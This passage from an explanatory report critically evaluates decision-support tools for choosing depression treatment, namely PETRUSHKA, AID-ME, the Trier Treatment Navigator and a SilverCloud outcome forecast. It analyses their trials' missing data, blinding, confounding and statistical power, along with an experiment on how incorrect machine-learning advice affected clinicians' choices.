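| Staying on the drug | 0.47 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoiding nausea | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoiding weight gain | 1 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Total if she minds only nausea | 0.29 | **0.67** | 0.47 |
| Total if she minds only weight gain | 0.49 | 0.33 | **0.78** |

Her answer about side effects decides whether B or C comes first.

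The ranking also depends heavily on the choice of conversion. If the values instead covered the full range of each scale, from 0 to 52 Hamilton points and from 0 to 100 percent, B's one-point advantage over fluoxetine in symptoms would be worth only 0.02, while its 12-percentage-point advantage in nausea would be worth 0.12. Side effects would then largely determine the ranking, even though the three weights are equal.

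Equal weights can also give side effects extra influence because the tool treats the three outcomes as independent. Patients often stop a drug because of its side effects, so those side effects can lower its score twice.

### Which information can change the ranking

The calculation uses the same predicted score on fluoxetine for all three drugs, so the records don't affect how the drugs rank on symptoms. If they had predicted 8 points for the woman instead of 14, the scores would be 8.0, 7.0 and 7.6, and B would still come first on symptoms. Only the ten characteristics in the trial model can make that ranking differ between patients.

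This limits how personalized the recommendations are. Psychiatric News Alert's *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) lists past antidepressant use and childhood maltreatment among the factors the tool uses to choose a drug. Neither is in the trial model, so neither can affect which drug has the best predicted symptom score. Maltreatment would be a weak predictor in any case, because only 24 of the 16,384 patients in the symptom model have it in their records.

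The records do have some influence through discontinuation. Each drug has one odds ratio, so the order on this outcome is the same for every patient, with C best and B worst, but the gaps between the drugs differ. For a patient with a 10 percent chance of stopping fluoxetine, the chances are 11.8 percent on B and 8.2 percent on C, a gap of 3.6 percentage points instead of 8.4. If the conversion uses a fixed scale, discontinuation will count for more in patients likely to stop. With the best-to-worst conversion in the table, this effect almost disappears, because fluoxetine's value for this patient would be 0.49 instead of 0.47.

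The same algebra applies to each side effect. If B causes less nausea than C in one patient, it does so in every patient. Patients can still get different rankings because they care about different side effects.

Apart from the exclusion of any drugs the clinician has ruled out, most of the personalization must therefore come from the ten trial characteristics and the patient's preferences. Ostinelli and colleagues do not report how much each contributes.

 

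The trial characteristics may contribute little to PETRUSHKA's rankings. In *Precision Mental Health*, the recommended choice between duloxetine and vortioxetine was the same for everyone. If this holds for other pairs of antidepressants, PETRUSHKA's rankings differ between patients mainly because of their preferences.

The team could measure how much each part of the tool matters without recruiting anyone. It could rerun the tool on data from past users, first giving everyone the same preferences and then giving everyone the average trial differences, and count how many shortlists change each time.

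### Accuracy before the trial

Ostinelli and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 4.56 for the symptom model in internal cross-validation but don't name the scale. The scale is almost certainly the PHQ-9, because Liu and colleagues report an error of 4.52 PHQ-9 points for the same kind of model and the same database.

An error of that size is only slightly better than guessing the average score for every patient. *Predicting outcomes at the individual patient level* (Liu, Ostinelli and colleagues, 2023) gives the average score after two months as 11.7, with a standard deviation of 6.3. If the scores followed a bell curve, predicting 11.7 for everyone would produce an average error of about 5 points. A simpler model in that study explained 20 percent of the variation. The most important predictor in the 2022 study, the starting PHQ-9 score, was about 25 times as important as the next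 one, but it was missing for 22 percent of patients and the team had to estimate it. The model for discontinuation had an AUC of 0.60.

*Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression* (Tomlinson, Furukawa and colleagues, 2019), the original protocol, planned to validate all the models externally on held-back records, such as those from one region. The 2022 study did something close to this for fluoxetine, testing on each of ten English regions in turn after training on the other nine. The average error was 4.53 points, ranging from 4.23 in Yorkshire and the Humber to 4.73 in the North East. The model therefore works about equally well across England, though all ten regions share one health system and one database.

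These figures provide little evidence about the quality of the recommendations, because the symptom ranking depends on predicted differences between drugs, which neither the cross-validation nor the regional test assessed.

The patients who later used the tool also had milder depression than those in the trials that supplied the differences. Participants in the 130 trials had an average Hamilton score of 23.9 at the start (standard deviation 4.0). In the trial of PETRUSHKA, the average was 16.3, according to Psychiatric Times, which is almost two standard deviations lower. Severity can change the ranking, so for many of these patients the model was making predictions near or outside the limits of its data.

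### The 2026 trial

*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder*, by Cipriani, Barros Parron Fernandes and colleagues (JAMA, March 2026), reports a randomized trial of 540 adults at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK. Of these, 271 were assigned to PETRUSHKA and 269 to usual care, in which clinicians chose the drug as they normally would. The main outcome was whether patients had stopped the prescribed antidepressant by week eight.

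| Outcome | PETRUSHKA | Usual care | Adjusted result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped for any reason by week 8 | 41 of 241 (17%) | 69 of 252 (27%) | Relative risk 0.62 (0.44–0.88) |
| Stopped because of side effects by week 8 | 22 of 241 (9%) | 39 of 252 (16%) | Relative risk 0.59 (0.36–0.97) |
| Average PHQ-9 score at week 24 | 7.1 (129 patients) | 9.2 (129 patients) | Difference −1.92 (−3.06 to −0.78) |
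| Average GAD-7 score at week 24 | 4.6 (133 patients) | 5.8 (126 patients) | Difference −1.39 (−2.26 to −0.52) |

After eight weeks, 83 percent of patients who used the tool were still taking the first drug, compared with 73 percent of those who did not, or about one more patient in every ten. Before the trial began, Tomlinson and colleagues had set 10 percentage points as a clinically relevant difference, and the observed difference was just over that. ISRCTN's *End of Trial Report* (2026), a summary for the public, exaggerates the result by describing patients who used the tool as around 40 percent more likely to continue. They were about 14 percent more likely to continue and 38 percent less likely to stop.

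By week eight, clearly fewer patients had discontinued their antidepressant in the PETRUSHKA group than in usual care, but symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups. The protocol also counts a change of medication as discontinuation, and Psychiatric Times reports that 15 patients in the PETRUSHKA group and 27 in usual care had switched drugs by then. The difference in switching may therefore account for 12 of the 28 fewer discontinuations in the PETRUSHKA group. Some of the switches may have been good decisions because the first drug was not working.

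The trial left out many people whom clinicians treat for depression. According to its registration (ISRCTN, 2022), it excluded anyone with a current or past substance use disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, and anyone who had already tried two or more antidepressants for the same episode.

### Missing patients

The main analysis is missing 30 of the patients assigned to PETRUSHKA and 17 of those assigned to usual care, some of whom turned out to be ineligible. This imbalance could favor the tool if the missing patients had usually stopped their medication. If half of them in each group had stopped, the overall rates of stopping would be 21 percent with PETRUSHKA and 29 percent with usual care. The difference would disappear if all 30 had stopped and all 17 had continued, which is very unlikely.

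The 24-week results are much less certain, because fewer than half of the patients in each group supplied a PHQ-9 score. If the missing patients had the same average score in both groups, the difference for everyone would be about 0.9 points instead of 1.9. If the missing patients in the PETRUSHKA group were about two points worse than those in usual care, there would be no difference. The true difference could also be larger than 1.9 points, and we can't tell from the published scores which is right. Cipriani and colleagues acknowledge that the "large amount of missing data" limits the validity of the results.

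### What patients knew

Patients and clinicians knew whether the tool had helped choose the drug. A patient who believes a drug was picked for them may put up with a few weeks of nausea, and may give more favorable answers on a questionnaire. Clinicians may also have been slower to suggest switching from a drug the tool had helped choose.

Trained assessors who did not know which group a patient was in also rated symptoms. Psychiatric News Alert reports that they found no significant differences between the groups at eight or 24 weeks. The improvement on the questionnaires may have come from patients' expectations, or the assessors may have seen too few patients to detect a modest benefit. The result therefore weakens the evidence on symptoms without refuting it.

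The researchers defend the open design on ethical grounds, arguing that a double-blind trial would have needed a placebo tool that made random recommendations, which could have harmed patients (quoted in Gratzer, 2026). But a placebo tool could instead collect the same preferences and then show every patient the three drugs with the best average results in trials, leaving out any that were unsafe for that patient. This would probably be no worse than usual care.

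A comparison of this kind would also test a simpler explanation, that the tool changed which drugs patients usually received. In usual care, 52 percent of patients received sertraline, 15 percent citalopram and 9 percent fluoxetine. With PETRUSHKA, 29 percent received mirtazapine, 28 percent escitalopram and 24 percent vortioxetine. If those three drugs are easier to stay on for most people, advising all clinicians to prescribe them might have worked as well. The spread across three drugs does not show that the tool matched drugs to individuals, because each patient chose from a list of three, and the spread could have been similar if everyone had seen the same list.

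The trial randomized individual patients instead of whole clinics, which HMP Global Learning Network's *Decision Tool Reduces Antidepressant Dropout in Major Depressive Disorder* lists among the limitations that the researchers acknowledge. Clinicians could have treated patients in both groups and applied what they learned from the tool to those in usual care. That would have made the groups more alike and the tool's benefit look smaller. But prescriptions differed greatly between the groups, which suggests that this did not happen much.

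### The effect of being asked

PETRUSHKA patients also had a conversation about side effects that usual care may not have included. They chose their drug from a list and knew what to expect from it. The conversation and the choice might have kept them on the drug even if the predictions were useless. This explanation would fit the review of patient preferences that Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues cite, in which getting the preferred treatment reduced dropout but not symptoms.

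The figures on side effects fit either explanation. Of the 28 fewer discontinuations, 17 came from fewer patients stopping because of side effects. The tool may have steered patients away from the side effects they minded most, or patients who had been warned about side effects may have tolerated them better. Rates of the side effects themselves would help distinguish these explanations, particularly if the assessors who recorded them did not know which group each patient was in.

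Andrea Cipriani, who led the trial, accepts that it cannot separate the benefit of better drug choice from that of shared decisions. In HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani says that separating the two would take a much larger sample and a different design, such as a factorial trial. Such a trial would randomly assign each patient twice, once to determine whether the clinician asks about preferences and once to determine whether the model ranks the drugs. Comparing the four groups would show what each part adds.

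### Reactions to the trial

Gregory Simon, a psychiatrist at Kaiser Permanente in Seattle, wrote the accompanying editorial. He raises several problems with the methods but supports the approach, concluding that "patient preference appears to offer important clinical benefit" with little risk, cost or delay. The editorial's title goes further, with the phrase "patient preferences beat biomarkers". The trial did not test biomarkers, and it did not test preferences separately from the model. Simon's practical point is still reasonable, since asking patients which side effects they want to avoid costs little and is hard to object to. Gratzer, who also admires the study, wonders whether its main lesson is the familiar one that patients do better when they have more say.

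Simon and the researchers suggest that the tool helps less when a psychiatrist is prescribing. Simon argues that psychiatrists have more experience with the newer drugs and that their patients may be more motivated to continue. The evidence for this difference is very thin. In primary care, 36 of 226 patients stopped with PETRUSHKA and 66 of 234 without it. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 33 patients in psychiatric care, of whom 5 of 15 stopped with the tool and 3 of 18 without it. Numbers this small are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm.

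No letters disputing the results seem to have appeared in print so far.

### PRADA and the tool's current status

The University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* says that the tool takes three minutes to use and calls the trial the first to show that a clinical prediction tool in mental health is effective. But the first StratCare trial had already reported a significant benefit in 2021. The announcement also says that long-term outcomes and cost-effectiveness need more research.

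PETRUSHKA does not appear to be in routine use in the NHS. *Oxford Precision Psychiatry Lab celebrates national award win* (NIHR Oxford Health Biomedical Research Centre, November 2026) reports that the team behind it won a Royal College of Psychiatrists award, but does not mention a wider rollout.

The team's next trial, PRADA, will compare PETRUSHKA with a version that also uses genetic information. According to the University of Oxford, it will recruit just over 2,100 adults in the UK, Pakistan and Ethiopia and measure the main outcome after eight weeks. The two tools will look identical, so neither patients nor clinicians will know which one they are using. A copy of the registration on Tundra Space, *Prescribing the Right Agent for Depression in Adults (PRADA)*, listed the trial as not yet recruiting on September 1, 2026, with a completion date of October 2028.

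PRADA solves the problem of blinding, but it will not show whether PETRUSHKA's own predictions matter, because patients in both groups will state their preferences and receive a ranked list. If the new version does better, the cause must be the drugs it recommends, since patients in both groups will otherwise have the same experience. But genetics might not explain the improvement, because the registration says the new version also takes account of which symptoms patients most want to relieve. PETRUSHKA will collect those answers but not use them.

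## AID-ME: a deep-learning tool in a small antidepressant trial

Like PETRUSHKA, software from the Montreal company Aifred Health ranks antidepressants for individual patients. It also guides clinicians through the weeks after the first prescription. In a randomized trial called AID-ME, 12 of 42 patients whose clinicians had the software reached remission, compared with none of 19 in the control group. The trial was very small and tested several kinds of help at once.

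### Questionnaires, guideline rules and a neural network

Patients use a website or phone app to fill in questionnaires, including the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 every week, and the clinician sees the scores.

A guideline module then applies fixed rules from the 2016 Canadian depression guideline. For example, if a patient's PHQ-9 score has not fallen by at least 25 percent after four weeks on a treatment, the module reminds the clinician that the guideline recommends switching drugs or adding one. It updates its advice at every visit and gives standard doses.

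The only part that learned from data is a neural network, which predicts the patient's chance of remission on each of eight single drugs and two combinations. The clinician sees these treatments listed from highest to lowest probability, along with the five answers that most influenced each prediction. The screen also shows the 43 percent remission rate among the patients the network was trained on. The network is a locked model meant for the first treatment decision, and it does not revise its predictions if that treatment fails.

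### What the network learned

For *Development and Validation of a Deep-Learning Model for Differential Treatment Benefit Prediction*, Benrimoh, Armstrong and colleagues (2024) pooled data on 9,042 adults with at least moderate depression to build the network. The data came from 22 studies conducted between 1991 and 2016. The network uses 25 patient characteristics, such as age, sex, race, insomnia and suicidal thoughts, plus the treatment. The team trained it on 80 percent of the patients, tuned it on 10 percent and tested it on the remaining 875.

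The AUC in the test group was 0.65, the minimum the team had set in advance. The network classified 60 percent of these patients correctly, compared with 57 percent for simply predicting that nobody would remit. Calibration was better, with predicted and observed remission rates differing by 3.4 percentage points on average and 8.7 at most. But the test patients came from the same studies as the training patients, so this was only an internal validation, as He and colleagues note. This network is the only model in their review that ranks drugs for each patient.

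The team avoided confounding by indication by using only studies that randomized patients or gave everyone the same treatment. But different studies tested different drugs, so pooling them can make differences between the studies' patients look like differences between the drugs. *Analysis of Features Selected by a Deep Learning Model* describes two of the sources. In the first step of STAR\*D, all 2,757 patients took citalopram. In CO-MED, patients took either escitalopram with a placebo or one of the two drug combinations that Aifred's software offers. If STAR\*D's patients were harder to treat, citalopram will look worse than escitalopram even if the drugs work equally well. The network cannot correct for this directly, because none of its inputs identifies the study. PETRUSHKA's developers reduced this problem by building their estimates from comparisons within trials.

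The network usually ranked escitalopram first, and its rankings of the other treatments varied more. Benrimoh and colleagues consider this plausible, because escitalopram had the highest remission rate in their data and had done well in an earlier meta-analysis. They acknowledge that escitalopram is a main source of the gains they predict. A clinic might therefore achieve much of the benefit by simply starting most patients on escitalopram.

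The team estimated those gains in two ways. The first averaged each test patient's highest predicted probability of remission, which gave 54 percent, compared with an actual remission rate of about 43 percent. This assumes the predictions are correct, and the highest of ten uncertain predictions tends to be an overestimate. The second used patients who happened to have received the network's top choice, 55 percent of whom remitted. But these patients came from the training and tuning data, so their outcomes had already shaped the network.

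To check for bias, the researchers compared predicted and observed remission rates by age, sex and race. They looked for groups whose predicted rate was more than 5 percentage points too low, and found none among groups of reasonable size. Some groups were very small, and the test data included only 22 Hispanic patients. This check can't show whether the network ranks drugs correctly within each group. A network that accurately reproduces a group's poor past outcomes would also pass.

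### The trial

*Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, by Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, reported the trial's results in August 2025. The researchers randomized 47 clinicians at nine sites in Canada and the United States, 25 to the software and 22 to a control group. The control group was stronger than usual care. Its patients used the same app, and its clinicians received the questionnaire results as PDFs and the same guideline training. These clinicians lacked only the guideline module and the network.

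Patients needed a MADRS score of at least 20 to enter. The main outcome was remission, a score below 11 at the patient's last rating during the 12-week study. Neither the patients nor the raters knew which group a patient was in.

The preprint *Artificial Intelligence in Depression* (Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues) gives a target of 325 to 350 patients. Delays during the COVID-19 pandemic used up its funding, and the trial stopped early with 74 eligible patients. The analysis covered the 61 who had a second MADRS rating.

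| Outcome | Software (42 patients) | Control (19 patients) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 12 (28.6%) | 0 | 0.01 |
| Score fell by at least half | 17 (40.5%) | 3 (15.8%) | 0.06 |
| Average improvement in MADRS points | 12.0 | 4.9 | 0.05 |
| Average improvement per week | 1.26 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

The weekly rate replaced a planned analysis of time to remission, which was impossible because no one in the control group reached remission. This measure may favor the software because depression often improves fastest at first, so patients who leave early can have high weekly rates. Six of the 42 patients in the software group left before the final visit, compared with one of the 19 controls.

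Three serious adverse events occurred, all in the software group: an emergency visit for suicidal thoughts, a short hospital stay after a panic attack with suicidal thoughts, and an overdose of six duloxetine pills. All three patients recovered, and the local investigators judged the events unrelated to the software. Because the software group was larger, chance alone would put all three events in that group about 36 percent of the time. The trial was too small to rule out uncommon harms.

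### Two more remissions

The main result depends on the complete absence of remissions among 19 people. Recomputing the same test (Fisher's exact test) with 12 of 42 remissions in the software group shows how quickly the evidence weakens:

| Remissions in the control group | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0 of 19 | 0.012 |
| 1 of 19 | 0.047 |
| 2 of 19 | 0.19 |

Benrimoh and colleagues argue that the true remission rate in the control group was probably about 10 percent and that seeing no remissions was bad luck. At that rate, the expected number of remissions among the 19 control patients is 1.9, and the chance of seeing none is 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5 percent. Seeing none is therefore unremarkable, but the most likely results at that rate were one or two remissions, which would have made the finding borderline or not significant.

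If the true remission rates were 29 percent with the software and 10 percent in the control group, only about a third of trials this size would reach significance. Most of those significant trials would have at most one remission in the control group, so they would tend to overestimate the benefit. Even if the software works, the real difference in remission rates is probably smaller than 29 percentage points.

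The 10 percent figure comes from two earlier studies of patients with similarly difficult depression. It fits this sample, since all the patients came from psychiatric services and about three quarters had recurrent depression. But the researchers planned the trial assuming a remission rate of 35 percent in the control group. At that rate, the chance of no remissions among 19 people is about 1 in 3,600.

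Across both groups, 20 percent of patients reached remission, less than half the 43 percent that clinicians saw on the screen. The network's probabilities were therefore probably too high for many of these patients, although it could still have ranked the drugs correctly.

Like StratCare's main analysis, the test does not account for similarity between patients of the same clinician. This probably matters less here than in larger trials, because clinicians who recruited patients had only about two each in the analysis.

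### Who joined and who was left out

Clinicians with the software recruited 53 patients, compared with 21 for those without it. The number of clinicians in each group explains little of this gap, and both groups spent about ten months in the study. Clinicians knew their group when they invited patients, which was also a weakness of the first StratCare trial. Those with the new tool may have been more eager to recruit and may have chosen patients they expected to do well with it.

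The measured differences do not clearly favor either group. Patients in the software group started with slightly worse depression (33 points versus 30) and more often had post-traumatic stress disorder (10 of 42 versus 1 of 19), while controls more often had alcohol problems (6 of 19 versus 6 of 42). With so few people, large differences can arise by chance, and unmeasured ones could matter as much. Benrimoh and colleagues also acknowledge that more motivated clinicians may have given better care.

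The analysis left out 11 of the 53 patients in the software group and 2 of the 21 controls because they had no second rating. If none of these 13 remitted, the remission rates would be 12 of 53 and 0 of 21, and the result would still be significant (p = 0.015). But if one of the two missing controls remitted and none of the missing software patients did, the p-value would rise to 0.09 and the result would no longer be significant.

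### Which part made the difference?

Usage records show that clinicians relied on the guideline module for much longer than on the network:

| Visit | Opened the guideline module | Opened the network's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 69% | 67% |
| Week 2 | 80% | 7% |
| Weeks 4–6 | 74% | 0% |
| Week 8 | 68% | 3% |
| Week 12 | 47% | 0% |

The network's developers intended clinicians to use it only at the first or second visit, so the drop in use after the first visit does not mean that clinicians had lost trust in it. Because of this drop, the network could affect little beyond the initial choice of drug, while the module could affect every later decision about doses, switches and additions.

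The developers' estimates suggest that the network cannot explain most of the difference in remission. They predicted that giving every patient the network's top choice would raise remission by 10 to 12 percentage points. Clinicians opened the predictions for at most about three quarters of patients, so even if they had always followed them, the gain would have been about 9 points, compared with the observed difference of 29.

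Other causes must account for the rest, such as the guideline module, differences between the groups, or chance. The module is a plausible cause, because the researchers cite earlier studies in which regular symptom measurement or rule-based treatment raised remission by more than 20 points. But the control clinicians also had symptom scores and guideline training, so the module should have made less difference here than in those studies.

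Evaluations of combined interventions often cannot show which part produced the benefit. Any benefit in StratCare may come from better matching or from more therapy, and any benefit in PETRUSHKA may come from the predictions or from the conversation about preferences. AID-ME can at best show that the whole package works, so a service that adopted only the network could not assume it would get the same benefit.

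### Testing the parts separately

In the preprint, Benrimoh and colleagues say that they could not add more groups to the trial and that showing clinicians fake predictions would have been ethically questionable. A factorial trial, like the one Cipriani suggested for PETRUSHKA, could separate the effects of the guideline module and the network's predictions without using fake predictions. All patients would fill in the questionnaires, and researchers would randomly give half of the clinicians the guideline module. For each patient, the software would randomly show either the network's predictions or a standard list of each drug's average remission rate in past trials.

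Comparing clinicians with and without the module would show what the rules add. Comparing patients of the same clinician would show whether personal predictions work better than averages, without differences between clinicians affecting the result. Both comparisons would include every patient. Patients and raters could be blinded, but clinicians could not be fully blinded because they might eventually notice that the standard list never changes.

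Such a trial would have to be large. The developers had set a 5-percentage-point rise in remission as the smallest worthwhile gain. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 35 percent, a trial needs about 1,400 patients per group, or 2,800 in total. The real difference could be smaller, because escitalopram would often be first on both lists and many patients would get the same drug either way.

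### The researchers' case and their ties to the company

Several outcomes favored the software, which is the best argument for the result. Patients in the software group improved by 7.1 more MADRS points on average, so the difference does not depend only on the threshold for remission. The raters did not know which group patients were in, and the control clinicians had better information than most clinicians have in practice. If the true remission rate in the control group was about 10 percent, the benefit would be close to the 20 percentage points the researchers had planned to detect. However, these outcomes all come from the same 61 people, so an unusual control group would distort all of them. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 7.1-point difference runs from about 0 to 14.

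Thirteen of the 35 people who wrote the trial paper, including lead author David Benrimoh, were employees or shareholders of Aifred Health. The company helped fund, design and supervise the trial, and the people who analyzed the data knew which group each patient was in. Such ties are common when a company tests its own product, and the blind ratings offer some protection against bias. But outsiders cannot easily check the work, because the final code and model are not public and the full protocol is available only on request.

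In the preprint, the team described the software as "safe and effective", but in the journal article they called the results preliminary and asked for larger replications by independent investigators. They also expect to improve the network with more varied data. A new version would need its own tests, particularly if it were trained on data from patients whose clinicians had seen the old version's recommendations.

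## The Trier Treatment Navigator: what therapists do with recommendations

A recommendation helps only if the clinician follows it when it is right and notices when it is wrong. In the first StratCare trial, the chosen treatment matched the recommendation for 89.7 percent of patients, but that figure can't show whether clinicians agreed with the software or deferred to it. The developers of the Trier Treatment Navigator, a system for psychotherapists at the University of Trier in Germany, looked more directly at what happened when therapists took its advice.

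### Similar patients and warning signals

*Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy* (Lutz, Schaffrath and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system recommends a strategy for the first ten sessions: solving the patient's problems, building motivation, or a mixture of the two. The system does not choose between types of therapy because therapists at the Trier clinic practice CBT.

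The recommendation comes from a nearest-neighbor method, which looks up the most similar patients among 1,234 whom the clinic has already treated. In the team's earlier work, similarity meant a short Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance applied to patient characteristics:

distance = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …]

Here x₁ and y₁ are the two patients' values on the first characteristic, and so on. Suppose a new patient scores 1.0 on severity and −0.5 on expectations of therapy, both on a standardized scale. A former patient with scores of 0.6 and −0.2 is at a distance of 0.5 and counts as similar, while one with scores of −1.0 and 1.0 is at a distance of 2.5 and does not.

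The software then calculates how much the similar patients improved under each strategy and graphs the results for the therapist. The differences can be unreliable because each comparison uses few patients. With 30 similar patients per strategy, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between two strategies would extend about half a standard deviation either way. Confounding by indication is also possible, since the earlier patients' therapists chose the strategies themselves.

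Once therapy begins, the patient answers 11 questions about symptoms at every session. The software predicts the patient's course of improvement based on similar former patients and, after the first four sessions, sets a limit above which a poor outcome becomes more likely. If the patient's score goes over the limit, the therapist sees a warning. Every five sessions, longer questionnaires check for problems in five areas: suicidality, motivation, the relationship with the therapist, social support and control of emotions. A warning in one of these areas links to worksheets, instructions and videos on dealing with the problem.

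All of this depends on patients filling in forms. Deisenhofer, Barkham and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing precision methods in personalizing psychological therapies*, point out that some patients are too ill for long assessments and others have trouble with the language. They also cite evidence that people get used to the routine.

Therapists can overrule any of the Navigator's recommendations. The system is a non-commercial research project. According to Eberhardt and colleagues, it now has one version for private practices and another for research clinics and training centers.

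### The trial of 538 patients

*Prospective Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System in Psychological Therapy* (Lutz, Deisenhofer and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial, which randomized 538 pairs of therapists and patients, 335 to therapy with the system and 203 to therapy without it. According to the protocol, *Randomized controlled trial to evaluate the effects of personalized prediction and adaptation* (Lutz, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2017), the therapists were still in training and each treated patients in both groups. This design prevents differences in skill between therapists from distorting the comparison. However, as in the PETRUSHKA trial, therapists could have applied what they learned from the system to patients in the other group.

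Access to the feedback did not improve outcomes overall. But patients whose therapists followed the recommended strategy in the first ten sessions did better than those whose therapists did not, with an effect size of about 0.3. Neither the trial's abstract nor the 2023 overview reports how many therapists followed the advice.

That number matters for interpreting the overall result. Suppose the recommended strategy helps by 0.3, and access to the system raises the share of patients who receive it from 35 to 65 percent. The average gain from access would be 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.09. A trial with groups of 335 and 203 patients has the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.25 or larger. Even if every therapist with access had followed the advice, and a third of the others had used the same strategy anyway, the average gain would be only 0.2. The trial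 could therefore easily have missed a real benefit.

The Trier study could also have missed a benefit from the warnings. Lutz and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which regular feedback on patients' progress improved outcomes by 0.14 to 0.15 on average, and by 0.17 to 0.29 among patients who were not doing well. The study found no overall effect, which neither contradicts nor supports these figures.

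### Why followers and non-followers are not comparable

The researchers randomized access to the system, and therapists then decided whether to follow its recommendations. Anything that influenced both that decision and the patient's progress could have produced the difference of 0.3.

In an invented example, the system recommends problem-solving for 100 patients, each of whom would improve just as much with any other strategy. Seventy have fairly stable lives and will improve by 8 points. The other 30 have a crisis during the first weeks and will improve by 3. Therapists stick to problem-solving with 60 of the stable patients but only 10 of those in crisis. The 70 patients whose therapists followed the advice improve by 7.3 points on average, and the other 30 by 4.7. Following the advice appears to add 2.6 points, but the difference arises only because therapists followed it more often with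 stable patients.

A patient's progress can also determine whether a therapist keeps following the recommendation. A therapist may start with problem-solving, as recommended, but switch to working on motivation when the patient becomes discouraged after four sessions. The researchers might count this as not following the recommendation, even though the poor response came first and led to the change.

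The therapists may have differed too. In the trial, their awareness of patients' symptoms, attitude to feedback and confidence in using it predicted outcomes. Feedback also seemed to work better for therapists who rated it useful. Lutz and colleagues conclude that the system works when clinics implement it well, which is plausible. But therapists may also rate feedback useful because their patients are improving, and conscientious therapists may both read the feedback and do better work in general.

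Later descriptions of the trial go beyond the evidence. In the 2023 overview, Lutz and colleagues write that following the recommended strategy "resulted in" the gain, but they don't mention that the trial found no overall effect. Deisenhofer and colleagues describe the recommended strategy as the patient's "optimal" one, although the trial did not establish that.

Researchers can keep the benefit of randomization by dividing the overall difference between the groups by the difference in how often their patients received the recommended strategy. Here the estimate would be very imprecise, and it would wrongly include any benefit from the warnings. Researchers could answer the question properly with a new trial that randomly shows therapists either the recommended strategy or one of the other two. They would compare patients by what the software showed, whatever the therapist then did. Since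 all three strategies are accepted practice, this should be ethically acceptable.

### A forecast for internet therapists

The Trier system suggests what therapists can do when a patient falls behind. *Incorporating a deep-learning client outcome prediction tool as feedback* (Hisler, Young and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a forecast that came without advice. The therapists worked for an NHS Talking Therapies service in Berkshire, England, and supported people taking an online CBT program called SilverCloud. Every 10 to 14 days, they reviewed each patient's activity and usually sent a written message of about 150 words.

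The forecast came from a neural network trained on 45,876 earlier users. It predicts whether a patient's PHQ-9 score will fall by at least 6 points, or the GAD-7 score by at least 4, by the end of treatment. In earlier tests it was right about 84 percent of the time. Therapists saw the forecast as one of five phrases, from "very unlikely to improve" to "very likely to improve". It changed as the patient completed more questionnaires. The forecast is purely prognostic. The researchers told therapists not to share it with patients.

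The researchers randomized 55 therapists and analyzed 51, 26 with the forecast and 25 without. The main analysis covers only 1,034 of the 2,394 patients mentioned in the abstract, because the network can make forecasts only for patients who started with high enough scores and completed at least three questionnaires.

Depression and anxiety improved at the same rate in both groups. Patients whose therapists had the forecast completed about 14 more activities in the program than the other group, which averaged 137, but they did not spend significantly more time on it.

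The researchers also looked separately at the 63 percent of patients whose first forecast was poor. These patients were an estimated 5 percent more likely to achieve a reliable improvement in depression if their therapist could see the forecast (p = 0.03). There was no such benefit for anxiety or in average scores. Hisler and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. It used four measures of improvement, and four independent tests would produce at least one statistically significant result by chance about 19 percent of the time.

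Therapists liked the tool. They rated it 4.3 for clarity, 3.7 for usefulness and 3.9 for wanting to keep it, on scales where 3 was neutral. About half said it led them to spend more time reviewing difficult cases. They also tended to agree that the forecasts confirmed their own assessments (3.8), which may explain why outcomes did not change. Therapists have little reason to act differently when a forecast matches what they already think, and a short written message every two weeks leaves little room to do so. Hisler works for Amwell, which sells SilverCloud, but if anything this makes the negative main result more credible.

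### Wrong advice about antidepressants

Neither trial shows what clinicians do when the advice is wrong, because nobody knew which recommendations were wrong. Researchers can find out by writing the advice themselves. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiment of this kind in psychiatry. In August 2019, 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0).

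Each clinician worked through 17 cases, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation supposedly from a machine-learning model. In a third of those 12, the recommended drug was one of the worst options. The recommendations came with no explanation, an uninformative one ("recommendations are based on patients' ICD-9 codes", meaning diagnosis codes), four facts from the patient's history, or prescribing rules of thumb, such as favoring sedating drugs for people who can't sleep.

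Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice, 0.384 with correct advice and 0.299 with incorrect advice. Only the drop with incorrect advice was significant. The table gives the averages for each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

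When the advice was wrong, scores fell the most if it was explained with facts from the patient's history, and only this explanation lowered them significantly below the scores without advice. A list of such facts, which AID-ME's software also provided, can make a bad recommendation look tailored to the patient without giving the clinician a way to check it. Clinicians were also about equally confident whether they had received good advice, bad advice or none, so their confidence did not indicate whether they had made a mistake.

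If a share c of the recommendations is correct, the clinicians' average score is roughly 0.384c + 0.299(1 − c), based on these averages. This equals the unaided score of 0.357 when c is about 0.68, so in this experiment, advice that was right less than about two thirds of the time would have lowered the clinicians' average score. The exact threshold is uncertain because the gain from correct advice could be due to chance.

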